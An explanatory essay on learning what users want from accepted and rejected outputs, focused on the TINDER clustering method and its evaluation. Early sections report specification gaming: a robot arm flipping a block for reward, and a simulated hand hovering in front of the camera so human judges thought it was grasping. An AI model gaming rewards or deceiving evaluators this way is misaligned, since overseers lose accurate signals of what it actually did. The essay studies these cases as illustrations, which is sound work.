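# Learning what people want from the outputs they accept and reject

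## Criteria that people recognise but cannot state

In accept-or-reject learning, a computer system works towards what a person wants by showing them outputs, which they accept or reject without giving reasons. It suits tasks where people can tell a good result from a bad one but cannot write down the difference, such as choosing a cover photograph or sorting a large set of records into useful groups. A user's *criterion* for a task is whatever determines whether an output is good. A *verdict* is one accept or reject of one output, and a *feedback round* is one cycle in which the system shows an output, the user gives verdicts and the system revises.

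The usual shorthand for a criterion that people recognise but cannot state is "I know it when I see it", from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). The court had to decide whether Ohio could punish Nico Jacobellis for showing a French film, *The Lovers*. Stewart thought the Constitution allowed criminal penalties only for hard-core pornography. He declined to define the term and doubted that he ever could, but wrote that this film did not qualify. Justice Harlan, who dissented, also found the legal tests hard to put into words, and thought the outcome depended in the end on how the material struck jurors and judges.

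Stewart's doubt turned out to be a little too strong. Two years later, in the Supreme Court case *Ginzburg v. United States*, he printed a description of what he had meant, borrowed from a government brief. In 1973 a majority of the Court agreed on a written test. A work is obscene under that test only if, among other things, it is "patently offensive" by the values of the community, as *Regulation of Obscenity*, a teaching page from UMKC's law school, summarises it. Somebody still has to look at the work and decide whether it is patently offensive, so the written test narrowed what was left to recognition but did not remove it.

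Software engineers also had customers who could recognise what they wanted but not state it. *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (Boehm, 2000) adapts Stewart's phrase as IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it", and lists it among the developments that had complicated the older practice of settling requirements before starting the design.

### The specification problem

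An *objective* is a formal quantity that designers build a system to maximise or minimise, such as the number of wrongly labelled images or the points earned in a game. The system optimises only that quantity, so anything the designer cared about but left out does not influence the result. This is called the specification problem. Some gap between the objective and what the designer wants is almost unavoidable, because the objective usually stands in for something broader. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of image recognition. Designers want a model that classifies any image correctly, but the objective they write down counts mistakes on one particular set of labelled images.

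*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the block over, which raised that face and was easier than picking the block up and placing it. A fuller objective would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both requirements are obvious after watching the arm flip the block, but easy to miss beforehand. A better learning algorithm does not help, because it is more likely to exploit the gap in the objective, whereas a weaker one might have arrived at roughly the intended behaviour by chance.

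A more recent case involved a much vaguer intention. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit OpenAI's models had of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. One source was a reward signal, a score used in training, that staff had designed to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers with the creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Responses in the Nerdy style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit also spread to answers outside that style. Someone writing a reward for playfulness would probably not think to mention goblins, but the staff who kept seeing them could tell that something was wrong without a written rule.

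In both cases the objective was faulty, and its designers could in principle repair it. Clustering, the division of data into groups without given labels, has a different problem. A clustering algorithm uses a score for how well a grouping fits the data, such as how close together the points in each group are. Srivastava, Zou and Sutton (2016), in *Clustering with a Reject Option*, call clustering ill-posed because many groupings of one data set can have similar scores. Suppose customers plotted by age and spending form four equal round clumps at the corners of a square. An algorithm set to find two groups can pair the clumps by age, young against old, or by spending, low against high. By symmetry, both groupings fit equally well. An analyst planning a campaign for pensioners needs the grouping by age, but the algorithm cannot determine that from the coordinates of the points.

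There are many more such choices in real data. In a workshop version of the work with the same title, Srivastava, Zou and colleagues (2016) divided 10,000 thumbnail photographs into ten groups, then asked their system for alternatives. The first division had a group with deer and another with horses. The next had a group of large animals and a group of horses with riders. A later one put birds and aeroplanes together. Someone sorting by subject would reject that group, but a designer looking for a winged shape might be pleased with it. Improving the score would not help, because the missing information is about what the analyst wants.

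### Why the criterion goes unstated

The obvious remedy is to ask the analyst. Whether that works depends on why the criterion is unstated in the first place.

Sometimes people have a settled criterion but cannot state it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observes that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", and gives the example of a familiar face. Almost any description of a friend fits millions of other people, yet we recognise the friend at a glance. The British police of the time had a file of slides showing 550 facial characteristics, from which witnesses chose the eyes, lips and chin closest to what they remembered. The resulting composite was still only one clue among others. Polanyi argues that we rely on the features in order to attend to the face. When we attend to the features one at a time, we can no longer rely on them in this way, much as a batsman who looks at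 the bat misses the ball.

People who are asked for their criteria may answer confidently and wrongly. Polanyi reports an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones. A system could therefore have learned the right criterion from their reactions but not from their explanations. Polanyi grants that experiments of this sort cover a narrow range. He also accepts that tacit knowledge can sometimes be made explicit, since a study of a cyclist's movements can identify some of what the cyclist does, but his point is that the cyclist could ride before anyone did the study.

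In other cases, people have no settled criterion to report. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who does not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that tread depth affects which terrain is safe. This person cannot usefully answer a question about tread depth, however well the system phrases it. The paper uses a distinction from economics between features that buyers can state when asked, features they form a view on only after seeing examples, and features that need a technical explanation first.

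Twenty-five people tested the idea by shopping for an imaginary sweater. Each person faced questions about ten features and could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. Of those who asked for examples of a feature, 85% then stated a preference about it, and explanations had the same effect in 75% of cases. The test is weak because any non-empty answer counted and nobody checked whether the preference lasted. It does show that people who don't answer a question directly will often answer it after seeing examples.

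*AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how well AI agents collaborate with users, includes "triggered" preferences, which form only when the agent brings up a relevant fact, so direct questions cannot reveal them. Data analysts are often in the same position. Srivastava and colleagues note that an analyst may have no well-specified objective before seeing the data, and revises the goal while exploring it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that people changed their criteria as they graded outputs, and called this criteria drift.

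The remaining reason, which is probably very common, is that the user could state the criterion but doing so would take too much effort. The software engineer Berry (1997) compares requirements to contracts, which are hard to get right because they have to cover situations that nobody has yet foreseen. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader who says they like tennis articles. This reader may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their own serve. Another sentence would clear that up, but it would leave open whether they also want tennis-themed satire.

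Li and colleagues write this cost into their formal goal. They look for a way of gathering a specification *s* that makes the following quantity small on average:

α · C(*s*) + β · A(*f*, *f̂*(*s*))

C(*s*) is the effort of producing the specification, perhaps measured by the number of words the user types. The function *f* represents the user's real preferences, *f̂*(*s*) is the model that a system learns from the specification, and A is the distance between the two. The weights α and β set how much effort and accuracy each count. In this formulation, an incomplete specification can be sensible, because at some point adding another clause takes more effort than the improvement in accuracy is worth. A yes or a no takes about as little effort as a single piece of feedback can, although the total effort depends on how many answers the system needs.

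Leaving things out of a request does more harm because systems don't reliably notice the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines deep research agents, AI systems that search for material and write up an answer. Underspecified requests lowered the quality of the answer in a large proportion of cases. Every agent's most common reaction was to carry on without recognising that anything was missing. When agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead instead of asking, and stating assumptions did not reliably improve the answers.

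### When recognising is the harder part

Learning from verdicts assumes that users can recognise a good output more easily than they can describe one. This is not always true, though it seems right for faces and sweaters, and Krakovna and colleagues think that evaluating an outcome is often easier than specifying it.

The criterion for a valid mathematical proof is easy to state, but it can be hard to recognise whether a long proof meets it. Every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by an accepted rule. Checking a 200-page proof may take weeks, because one bad step invalidates it and the pages around that step can look correct. A reader who accepts or rejects such a proof after skimming it is judging its style. It makes more sense to have a program check each line against the stated criterion.

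The user may also be unable to see what matters. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts from video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it were grasping. The judges could have described what grasping is, but they judged wrongly because the video did not show whether the hand was holding the object. Some qualities of ordinary goods are also invisible in a picture, such as whether a sweater's dye is certified toxin-free.

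OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The problem was how often goblins appeared across answers, so a user judging one answer at a time might have had good reason to accept each one.

### From verdicts to probabilities

A magazine editor might have to choose a cover photograph from an archive of several thousand, using a system that shows one photograph at a time for the editor to accept or reject. Asked what would make a good cover, the editor mentions "presence" but can't explain further. Part of the criterion is probably tacit, and part may form only as the editor sees the photographs. It is fairly safe to assume that the editor can recognise a cover that looks right, but less safe to assume that the editor can tell how well it will sell.

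The system needs a way to learn from a rejection that comes without a reason. Suppose it considers two candidate criteria. The editor may want a calm picture with plenty of empty space (A) or a human face looking out at the reader (B). The probabilities that the system assigns to A and B before it has any evidence are called the *prior*, and here they are 50% each. The system then shows the editor a picture of a crowded market with one trader looking into the camera, and the editor rejects it.

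The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed evidence if a given possibility were true. An editor who wanted calm would very likely reject the market, say with probability 0.9. An editor who wanted a face might still reject it for some other reason, say with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule combines these numbers into the *posterior*, the probabilities after the evidence, which are proportional to prior times likelihood:

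P(A | rejection) = P(rejection | A) · P(A) / [P(rejection | A) · P(A) + P(rejection | B) · P(B)]

For A the product is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and for B it is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, makes them add up to one, which gives A 75% and B 25%.

Those figures become the prior for the next round. The system shows a different busy scene with a face in it, and the editor rejects that too. The rejection probabilities are again 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, so the products are 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and the probability of A rises to 0.675 / 0.75, or 90%. Each rejection triples the odds of A against B, from even to 3 to 1 and then to 9 to 1.

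The second step is valid only if the two rejections are independent given the criterion, meaning that the first does not change the chance of the second. If the second photograph showed the same market a moment later, an editor who had rejected the first would reject it too under either criterion. The two likelihoods would then be nearly equal, and A would stay close to 75%. The 90% is also relative to the criteria that the system listed. If the editor actually wants warm colours, which are not on the list, the calculation still favours A.

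The same rule underlies a standard way of clustering, the *mixture model*. It treats each item in the data as the product of two steps: first chance picks a group, then it draws an item from that group's own distribution. If *h* labels the group, *x* is the item and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model (how large each group is, where its centre lies, how widely it spreads), the probability of the item is a sum over the groups:

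p(*x* | θ) = Σ p(*h* | θ) · p(*x* | *h*, θ)

Fitting the model means finding values of θ that make the whole data set probable. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each item belongs to each group. Suppose the first group holds 60% of the archive and the second 40%, and photographs as dark as this one are three times as common in the second group as in the first. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so this photograph belongs to the first group with probability one third and to the second with probability two thirds.

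In a mixture model the candidates are settings of θ, each of which yields a grouping, where the editor's case had only A and B. Take the two settings that split the square of customers by age and by spending. They fit the data equally well, so their likelihoods are equal and cancel:

p(θ₁ | data) / p(θ₂ | data) = p(θ₁) / p(θ₂)

Any preference the posterior has between the two groupings comes entirely from the prior. A user's rejection can therefore have an effect by changing the prior, even when more data of the same kind would have none. Srivastava and colleagues change the prior in their method, TINDER.

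## Turning rejections into a new prior: the TINDER method

TINDER (Technique for INteractive Data Exploration via Rejection) is a clustering method in which the user only has to accept or reject the result. Most other interactive clustering methods need more from the user, such as an instruction to merge two groups.

TINDER has two versions, both from 2016. In the simpler one, the analyst rejects a whole clustering and gets a different one. In the fuller one, the analyst judges each group separately and may give no opinion. Both versions change the prior over the model's settings, θ, and then refit the same mixture model to the same data.

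Srivastava and colleagues describe this as *prior elicitation*, which means turning beliefs a person has not expressed mathematically into a prior distribution. Statisticians normally do it to capture an expert's knowledge before an analysis. Here each verdict gives the system a little information about which groupings the analyst would find useful. The method assumes that a rejection is evidence of this kind.

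### One feedback round

The system first produces an ordinary clustering by fitting a mixture model with a fixed number of groups and a starting prior π₀. The fitted settings are θ₀. In the experiments π₀ was flat, with the same value for every θ, so the first clustering depended only on how well the model fitted the data.

The system then shows the groups to the analyst, for example by displaying the photographs most typical of each. An analyst who is satisfied can stop there and use the clustering. Otherwise the system turns the verdicts into a new prior. Before round *t* it is:

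πₜ(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) · exp{−β f₀(θ, θ₀)} · exp{−β f₁(θ, θ₁)} · … · exp{−β fₜ₋₁(θ, θₜ₋₁)}

Each past round contributes one factor. The settings θₛ produced the clustering that the analyst saw in round *s*, and fₛ(θ, θₛ) measures how badly a candidate θ fits the verdicts from that round. If the analyst rejected everything, fₛ is the similarity between the candidate's clustering and the rejected one. The factor equals 1 when the similarity is zero and shrinks towards 0 as the similarity grows. β sets how quickly it shrinks.

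Next, the system looks for the θ that is most probable given both the data and the new prior. That is the same as maximising this objective:

Lₜ(θ) = Σⱼ log p(*xⱼ* | θ) − β Σₛ fₛ(θ, θₛ) + log π₀(θ)

The first term is the fit to the data, added up over all items. The second is the penalty for ignoring past verdicts, and the third is the starting prior. (The published formula starts the sum over rounds at *s* = 1, which would leave the first clustering unpenalised. The product in the prior starts at 0, and that is surely what the sum should do too.)

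The system shows the clustering that belongs to the best θ, and the next round begins. It keeps only this θ because calculating the whole posterior would take too long. The analyst therefore cannot see whether a quite different clustering was almost as good.

Penalties from earlier rounds stay in the formula. Otherwise, if two clusterings fit the data well, the system could bring back the first after the user rejects the second.

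### Measuring whether two groupings are the same

For a complete rejection, *f* has to be large when the new clustering puts the same items together as the rejected one. An obvious approach is to compare the labels item by item and look for the clustering with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the rejected one. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

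This fails because the labels are arbitrary. In the example of the four clumps of customers, suppose the first clustering puts young customers in group 1 and old customers in group 2, with 99% confidence for each customer, and the analyst rejects it. If the system keeps the same split but swaps the numbers, every customer goes from 99% in one group to 99% in the other, a divergence of about 4.5. If it splits by spending instead, with low spenders in group 1 and high spenders in group 2, half the customers keep their old number, so the average divergence is about 2.25. A system that maximizes divergence would therefore return the grouping the analyst had just rejected, with the numbers swapped.

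TINDER uses *mutual information* instead, which measures how much an item's label in one clustering reveals about its label in the other. Imagine picking a random customer and looking up both the new label *h* and the old label *hₛ*. With N customers, the probability of each pair of labels is:

p(*h*, *hₛ*) = (1/N) Σⱼ p(*h* | *xⱼ*, θ) · p(*hₛ* | *xⱼ*, θₛ)

The mutual information adds up the following over all pairs of labels:

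fₛ(θ, θₛ) = Σ p(*h*, *hₛ*) · log [ p(*h*, *hₛ*) / (p(*h*) · p(*hₛ*)) ]

If the old and new labels are independent, p(*h*, *hₛ*) equals p(*h*) · p(*hₛ*), so every logarithm is zero, and the sum is zero too. Renaming the groups only reorders the terms, which doesn't change the sum.

The calculation for the customers is simplest if we treat each assignment as certain. If the analyst has rejected the split by age and the new clustering repeats it, half the customers have the labels (1, 1) and half have (2, 2). Each label has probability ½, so both terms are ½ · ln(½ / ¼), and their sum is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the names are swapped, the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the total is still ln 2. For a split by spending, each of the four pairs has probability ¼, so every term is ¼ · ln(¼ / ¼) = 0.

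| New clustering after the split by age is rejected | Mutual information | Factor in the prior at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| By age, same names | ln 2 | 1/1024 |
| By age, names swapped | ln 2 | 1/1024 |
| By spending | 0 | 1 |

The factor is 1/1024 because exp(−10 ln 2) = 2⁻¹⁰. Since the two splits fit the data equally well, the split by spending becomes 1,024 times as probable as the split by age. On synthetic data with four such clumps, Srivastava and colleagues set β to only 1 and still got a different clustering after each of two complete rejections.

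Real clusterings rarely tie like this, so the choice of β matters more. Suppose the analyst has rejected the split by age, but the data are 100 times as probable under that split as under the split by spending. At β = 10, the penalty outweighs this difference, and the split by spending is about 10 times as probable as the split by age. At β = 1, the penalty only halves the prior probability of the split by age, which is still 50 times as probable as the split by spending, so the analyst sees it again.

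These gaps in fit tend to grow with the size of the data set, because the log-likelihood adds a term for every item. The mutual information, however, can't exceed ln 10 (about 2.3) with ten groups, no matter how many items there are. β therefore has to be larger for larger data sets. Srivastava and colleagues used 1,000 for their 10,000 photographs, and recommend choosing β so that the penalty and the log-likelihood have the same order of magnitude. That is a sensible way to get a visibly different clustering, but it sets β without using anything the analyst said or did.

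A clustering can also have low mutual information with the rejected one and still be useless. In an early version of the work, Srivastava and colleagues fixed one of two groups on the synthetic data and calculated the penalty for every possible centre of the other. The penalty was lowest in two places. One gave a sensible new grouping, and the other put the second group directly on top of the first. When the groups coincide, every item is equally likely to belong to either, so the labels contain no information about the rejected clustering or anything else. The likelihood normally rules this out because two groups in the same place leave much of the data unexplained, but the penalty may outweigh the likelihood if β is too high.

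### Verdicts on individual groups

Rejecting everything is wasteful if some of the groups are good. The fuller version of TINDER splits the mutual information into a share for each old group. The share of old group *hₛ* is the part of the sum in which *hₛ* appears:

share(*hₛ*) = Σₕ p(*h*, *hₛ*) · log [ p(*h*, *hₛ*) / (p(*h*) · p(*hₛ*)) ]

The share is never negative, and it is large when the new labels still identify the members of the old group. For each round, fₛ is the total share of the rejected groups minus the total share of the accepted groups. Subtracting the accepted groups' share gives a higher prior probability to clusterings that keep those groups distinct. Both totals exclude groups on which the analyst expressed no opinion. If the analyst rejects every group, the formula is the same as in the simpler version.

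Suppose the magazine editor's archive falls into three equal groups: portraits, landscapes and street scenes. The editor accepts the portraits, rejects the street scenes and has no opinion on the landscapes. If the system repeats this clustering, each group has a share of ⅓ ln 3, or about 0.37. The shares of the portraits and the street scenes cancel, so *f* is 0 and the factor in the prior is 1.

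Suppose the system keeps the portraits together and mixes the landscapes and street scenes evenly across the other two groups. The share of the portraits stays at 0.37, but the share of the street scenes falls to ⅓ ln 1.5, or about 0.14. This makes *f* about −0.23. At β = 10 the factor is about 10, so the new clustering has about ten times the prior probability of the old one. If the system instead kept the street scenes together and mixed the portraits with the landscapes, *f* would be +0.23 and the factor about one tenth.

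Under this formula, splitting a rejected group into smaller ones does not reduce the penalty, a side effect that Srivastava and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the system divides the street scenes into day and night, so that each new group contains only street scenes. Either new label still identifies a photograph as a street scene, so the share stays at exactly ⅓ ln 3. An editor who rejects the street scenes because the group is too broad wants this split, but the rejection makes the system more likely to mix street scenes with other pictures. An accepted group can likewise be split without any loss of reward.

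### Fitting the model while the analyst waits

People usually fit mixture models with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current θ to calculate the probability that each item belongs to each group. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the size, centre and spread of each group. Both steps are fast because the items contribute separately.

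TINDER's penalty rules out the usual shortcut for large data sets, which is to update θ from a small batch of items at a time. The probabilities p(*h*, *hₛ*) are averages over all the items, and they appear inside a logarithm, so the penalty can't be split into a sum with one term per item.

Srivastava and colleagues get around the problem by giving each item its own adjustable membership probabilities, separate from those that θ implies. They add a second penalty for any difference between the two. The fitting then alternates between these steps:

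1. Adjust the separate memberships to make the clustering less like the rejected groups, while keeping them close to the memberships that θ implies.
2. Re-estimate θ from the separate memberships, exactly as in ordinary EM.

Step 1 accounts for most of the time saved. For each past round, the system stores a table of the probabilities p(*h*, *hₛ*), which has only 100 entries when there are ten groups. When one photograph's membership changes, the system subtracts that photograph's old contribution from the table and adds the new one, without going through the other 9,999 photographs again.

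Ordinary EM never makes its objective worse from one step to the next, but this version lacks that guarantee. If the two sets of memberships agree at the end, the result is still a local maximum of Lₜ, meaning no small change to θ would improve it. They will agree if the second penalty is strong enough, and it is easy to check whether they do.

In 2016, a feedback round took a few seconds on 640 pictures of faces and just under a minute on the 10,000 thumbnails, about as long as ordinary EM without feedback. A minute is bearable if the analyst needs three or four rounds, but slow for someone who wants to browse alternatives quickly.

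### Earlier work on alternative clusterings

Methods before TINDER also looked for a second good answer. *Alternative clustering* looks for clusterings of the same data that all fit well but differ from one another. *A Principled and Flexible Framework for Finding Alternative Clusterings* (Qi and Davidson, 2009) gives the example of grouping loan applications to identify bad loans and getting groups that fall along racial lines. Someone with that result may want a different clustering that fits about as well.

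Qi and Davidson show that an unwanted clustering may have no opposite, meaning a clustering that separates all items that were together and joins all items that were apart. Suppose the unwanted clustering pairs *a* with *c*, *b* with *d*, and *e* with *f*. Its opposite would have to put *c* with both *d* and *e*, and *d* with *f*, because those items were apart before. That would put *e* and *f* in the same group, but they were together before and now have to be apart. Methods for alternative clustering therefore look for low similarity to the old clustering instead of trying to reverse it.

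*Simultaneous Unsupervised Learning of Disparate Clusterings* (Jain, Meka and Dhillon, 2008) presents Decorrelated *k*-means, an algorithm that finds two clusterings at once. It is based on *k*-means, which places each item in the group with the nearest centre. It looks for clusterings that each fit the data well and penalises correlation between them. The user gives no verdicts while it runs and can only choose between the finished results.

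CAMI, a method from 2010, is closer to TINDER. Srivastava and colleagues say that their objective reduces to CAMI's if the user rejects every group and the system fits all the clusterings together. Most of the mathematics for complete rejections was therefore already known. TINDER also lets the user judge individual groups, produces clusterings one at a time in response, and has a faster fitting procedure.

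Srivastava and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work with this kind of accept-or-reject feedback on individual groups, but Qi and Davidson had already let users specify which groups to keep and which to reject. Their method transforms the data and leaves the clustering algorithm unchanged. It measures how far, and in which directions, each item in an unwanted group lies from the centres of the other groups. It then compresses the data most along the directions where those distances are largest, which brings items closer to groups they did not belong to before.

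Qi and Davidson also used four clumps at the corners of a square. They started from a split into top and bottom, and the method scaled vertical distances by 0.165 and horizontal distances by 0.320. This put the top and bottom clumps much closer together than the left and right ones, so an ordinary clustering algorithm split the data into left and right.

On three standard data sets, they tested the option of keeping a group by asking the method to keep the largest one. In the new clusterings, 73%, 74% and 99% of that group's members were still together. This measure ignores any outsiders who join the group, so a group absorbed whole into a much larger one would score 100%. Unlike TINDER, the method starts from one given clustering and has no prior that accumulates verdicts over several rounds. However, it works with many clustering algorithms, whereas TINDER needs a probabilistic model.

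### Tests of TINDER

The main test of the simpler version was whether complete rejections produce more varied clusterings than the easier alternative of rerunning EM from random starting points. Srivastava and colleagues ran it on their 10,000 thumbnails from CIFAR10, a data set of photographs in ten labelled classes. They measured overlap with the adjusted Rand score, which is based on whether two clusterings agree about which pairs of items belong together and which belong apart. The score is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

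Random restarts gave clusterings with overlap scores of roughly 0.5 or more, while TINDER's clusterings overlapped far less. This held for every number of groups tested between 5 and 25. After five rejections, TINDER produced separate groups for ships, cats, birds and aeroplanes, none of which appeared in the first clustering.

The variety came with some loss of quality. Srivastava and colleagues measured quality by *purity*, the share of items that belong to the most common class in their group. TINDER's clusterings had lower purity than those from random restarts, although the abstract describes them as equivalent in quality. The lower purity is expected from the formula, because each rejection excludes some good clusterings along with the bad ones.

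In an early version of the work, the system also grouped 1,500 papers from the machine-learning conference NIPS by the words they used. Srivastava and colleagues again found much more variety than with random restarts. One group had typical words such as "unit", "layer", "hidden" and "phonetic". In the next clustering, its papers split up and joined several other groups, including one about synapses and firing. The papers had no class labels, so this test could not measure purity.

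For the fuller version, Srivastava and colleagues wrote a program to simulate a user who wanted the clustering given by the labels. The program had the true class of every picture. It rejected any group with a purity below 50% and accepted the rest. TINDER ran until the program accepted every group, which took four rounds on average. The other methods then produced the same number of clusterings. The researchers had extended one of these methods, Decorrelated *k*-means, to produce more than two clusterings.

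The experiments used CIFAR10, with ten groups, and 640 pictures of 20 people's faces, with eight groups. The face pictures had separate labels for who the person was, their gender and the direction they were facing. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. Purity is for the best clustering in each set. Overlap is the average adjusted Rand score between the clusterings in a set, so lower overlap means more variety.

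| Method | Purity, CIFAR10 | Purity, person | Purity, gender | Purity, pose | Overlap, CIFAR10 | Overlap, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Decorrelated *k*-means | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| TINDER, rejecting everything | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| TINDER, verdicts on each group | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

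The overlap figures strongly support the idea that complete rejections lead to varied clusterings. TINDER's overlap on CIFAR10 is 0.15, far below that of both other methods. Decorrelated *k*-means did badly there because it kept alternating between two similar clusterings, though it was designed to produce only two. Verdicts on each group make the clusterings less varied, as they should, because they steer the system towards one particular clustering.

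The evidence that verdicts improve quality is weaker than the table suggests. The results on the face pictures don't fit the procedure the researchers describe. There were 32 pictures of each of 20 people but only eight groups, so purity by person could not exceed 8/20, or 0.40, even if each group contained all the pictures of one person and the remaining pictures were spread among the groups. If every group is at least 50% pure, overall purity is at least 0.50. The program therefore cannot have accepted every group when judging by person, and since purity for pose averaged 0.44, it cannot always have done so for pose either. TINDER must have stopped for some other reason, which the paper does not give.

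The gender labels have a different problem. There are only two, so the more common one always makes up at least half of any group, and under the stated rule the program could never have rejected anything. The rise in purity from 0.87 to 0.93 may have come from accepted groups or something else in the set-up, but it cannot have come from rejections.

On CIFAR10, purity rose from 0.89 or 0.90 to 0.93. The task was unusually easy because the system worked from features produced by a neural network rather than from the raw pictures. The network had trained on CIFAR10's own training pictures, so it had already learned to separate the classes that the simulated user was looking for, which is probably why random restarts alone reached 0.89. An analyst with an unusual purpose, such as finding winged shapes, would not have features trained for that purpose. The paper also does not report how much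 the results varied over the 20 repetitions, so a difference of three or four points is hard to judge.

Reporting the best clustering in each set also hides the loss of quality seen when the simpler version was tested. The set seems to include the first clustering. If it does, the set's score can never be lower than that clustering's purity, however bad the later ones are. Srivastava and colleagues justify the measure by saying that an analyst can look through the set and choose the most useful clustering. That is reasonable if the analyst can recognise the best one, but the measure does not show that the last clustering is better than the first.

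The comparison is also uneven because TINDER gets information about the true classes from the program's verdicts, up to ten in each CIFAR10 round, while the other methods get none. This information very likely helps TINDER. A more informative test would give the same verdicts to another method that can use them, such as Qi and Davidson's.

Srivastava and colleagues used a simulated user in all of these experiments because it let them compare the algorithms without the complications of designing an interface. But the simulated user could calculate the exact purity of a group of a thousand pictures, whereas an analyst would probably look at the most typical few and might accept the group even if the rest were much more mixed. The simulated user also had a fixed criterion from the start. TINDER was partly intended for analysts who form their criterion while exploring the data, and they might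 give quite different verdicts.

There appears to be no published test of TINDER with human analysts since then, and no extension by other researchers. Srivastava and colleagues suggested extending it to topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. The penalty should work there too, because it needs only a model that assigns each item a hidden label from a fixed list and that a computer can fit in reasonable time.

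## What a rejection is evidence of

When an analyst rejects a clustering, TINDER multiplies the prior by a factor that is small for similar clusterings. There are three ways to justify this step. On the *elicitation reading*, the analyst already had a prior, and the rejection reveals part of it. On the *evidence reading*, the prior stays the same and the rejection is new data, which the system should weigh with a likelihood. On the *constraint reading*, the rejection expresses a preference and is not evidence about θ, so the penalty carries out a request for something different.

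The choice between them affects how large β should be, whether the system can learn anything from a group the analyst ignored, and whether an old rejection should still count when the analyst moves on to new data.

### Rejections that reveal a prior

Srivastava and colleagues adopt the elicitation reading when they describe TINDER as prior elicitation. Statisticians find elicitation especially useful when data are scarce. *Uncertain Judgements*, by O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, gives the examples of nuclear safety and terrorist attacks, where expert knowledge may be the only good information.

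An expert does not have to state probabilities for this to work. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes questions about a model's parameters from questions about things people can observe. Nobody has an opinion about one of the thousands of weights in a neural network, but an expert may well be able to judge whether the network's predictions look plausible. TINDER has the same advantage, because the analyst looks at photographs and doesn't have to think about the centre or spread of a group.

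Some statisticians infer priors from yes-or-no decisions. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2023) uses prisoners' first interviews with New York State's parole board, which refused parole to 6,962 prisoners and granted it to 2,618. The researchers fit a model that predicts the board's decision from information about the prisoner, then treat the predicted probability of refusal as an approximation of the board's own probability that the prisoner would reoffend. The method requires no statistical knowledge from the board members, who probably take more care over real decisions than over hypothetical questions.

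The approximation relies on a conjecture that uncertainty about the decision mirrors the expert's uncertainty about the event. This can be badly wrong if the expert also considers what is at stake. Suppose the board refuses every prisoner it thinks has more than a 20% chance of reoffending. If it thinks a prisoner has a 25% chance, the model would learn that refusal is almost certain and so put the chance of reoffending close to 100%. A decision depends on what people want as well as what they believe, and we can't separate the two from the decisions alone.

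The main objection to treating the rejection of a clustering as prior elicitation is that the rejection doesn't report what the analyst expects. Prior elicitation aims for a prior that accurately reflects a domain expert's expectations, according to *elicito* (2025), which presents a software package for the purpose. An analyst who rejects the split of customers by age may already know that the customers form a young group and an old group, but have no use for that fact today.

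The best reply is to let θ stand for the grouping that would be most useful to this analyst. A prior over θ can then include what the analyst wants without misrepresenting it as what the analyst expects of the customers. TINDER seems to need this, but it creates a problem with the likelihood, p(*x* | θ), which still measures how well θ explains the customers, not how useful it is.

Timing is also a problem. A prior should come before the data, but TINDER's analyst has already seen a clustering of that data. The similarity measure *f* also depends on the data, because it averages over the actual items. And if the analyst's goal changes during the exploration, as Srivastava and colleagues expect, the rejection can't simply reveal something the analyst had from the start.

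Experiments on elicitation give more reason for doubt. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes one in which people on training courses gave the probability that the number of Muslims in England and Wales in the 2011 census was above 8 million, and the probability that it was above 2 million. The order of the questions was random, and about 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average to both questions, and this pattern appeared in all ten courses with one small exception. In a smaller experiment on China's medals at the next Olympics, splitting the lowest category in two raised the total probability people gave it from 0.077 to 0.104.

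These people were not reporting fixed probabilities they already held. The first clustering on the screen probably has a comparable effect on an analyst's later verdicts.

Phillips (1970), in *The ‘true probability’ problem*, suggests that we can accept such results without giving up on elicitation if we discard the idea of a "true" probability. People state a probability by turning a feeling of uncertainty into a number, and many things can influence both the feeling and the conversion. On this view, elicitation produces a prior that the person can reasonably use, instead of uncovering one that was already there. O'Hagan's own remedy is to have experts review the evidence, give a plausible range before any other estimate, and then challenge their own answers.

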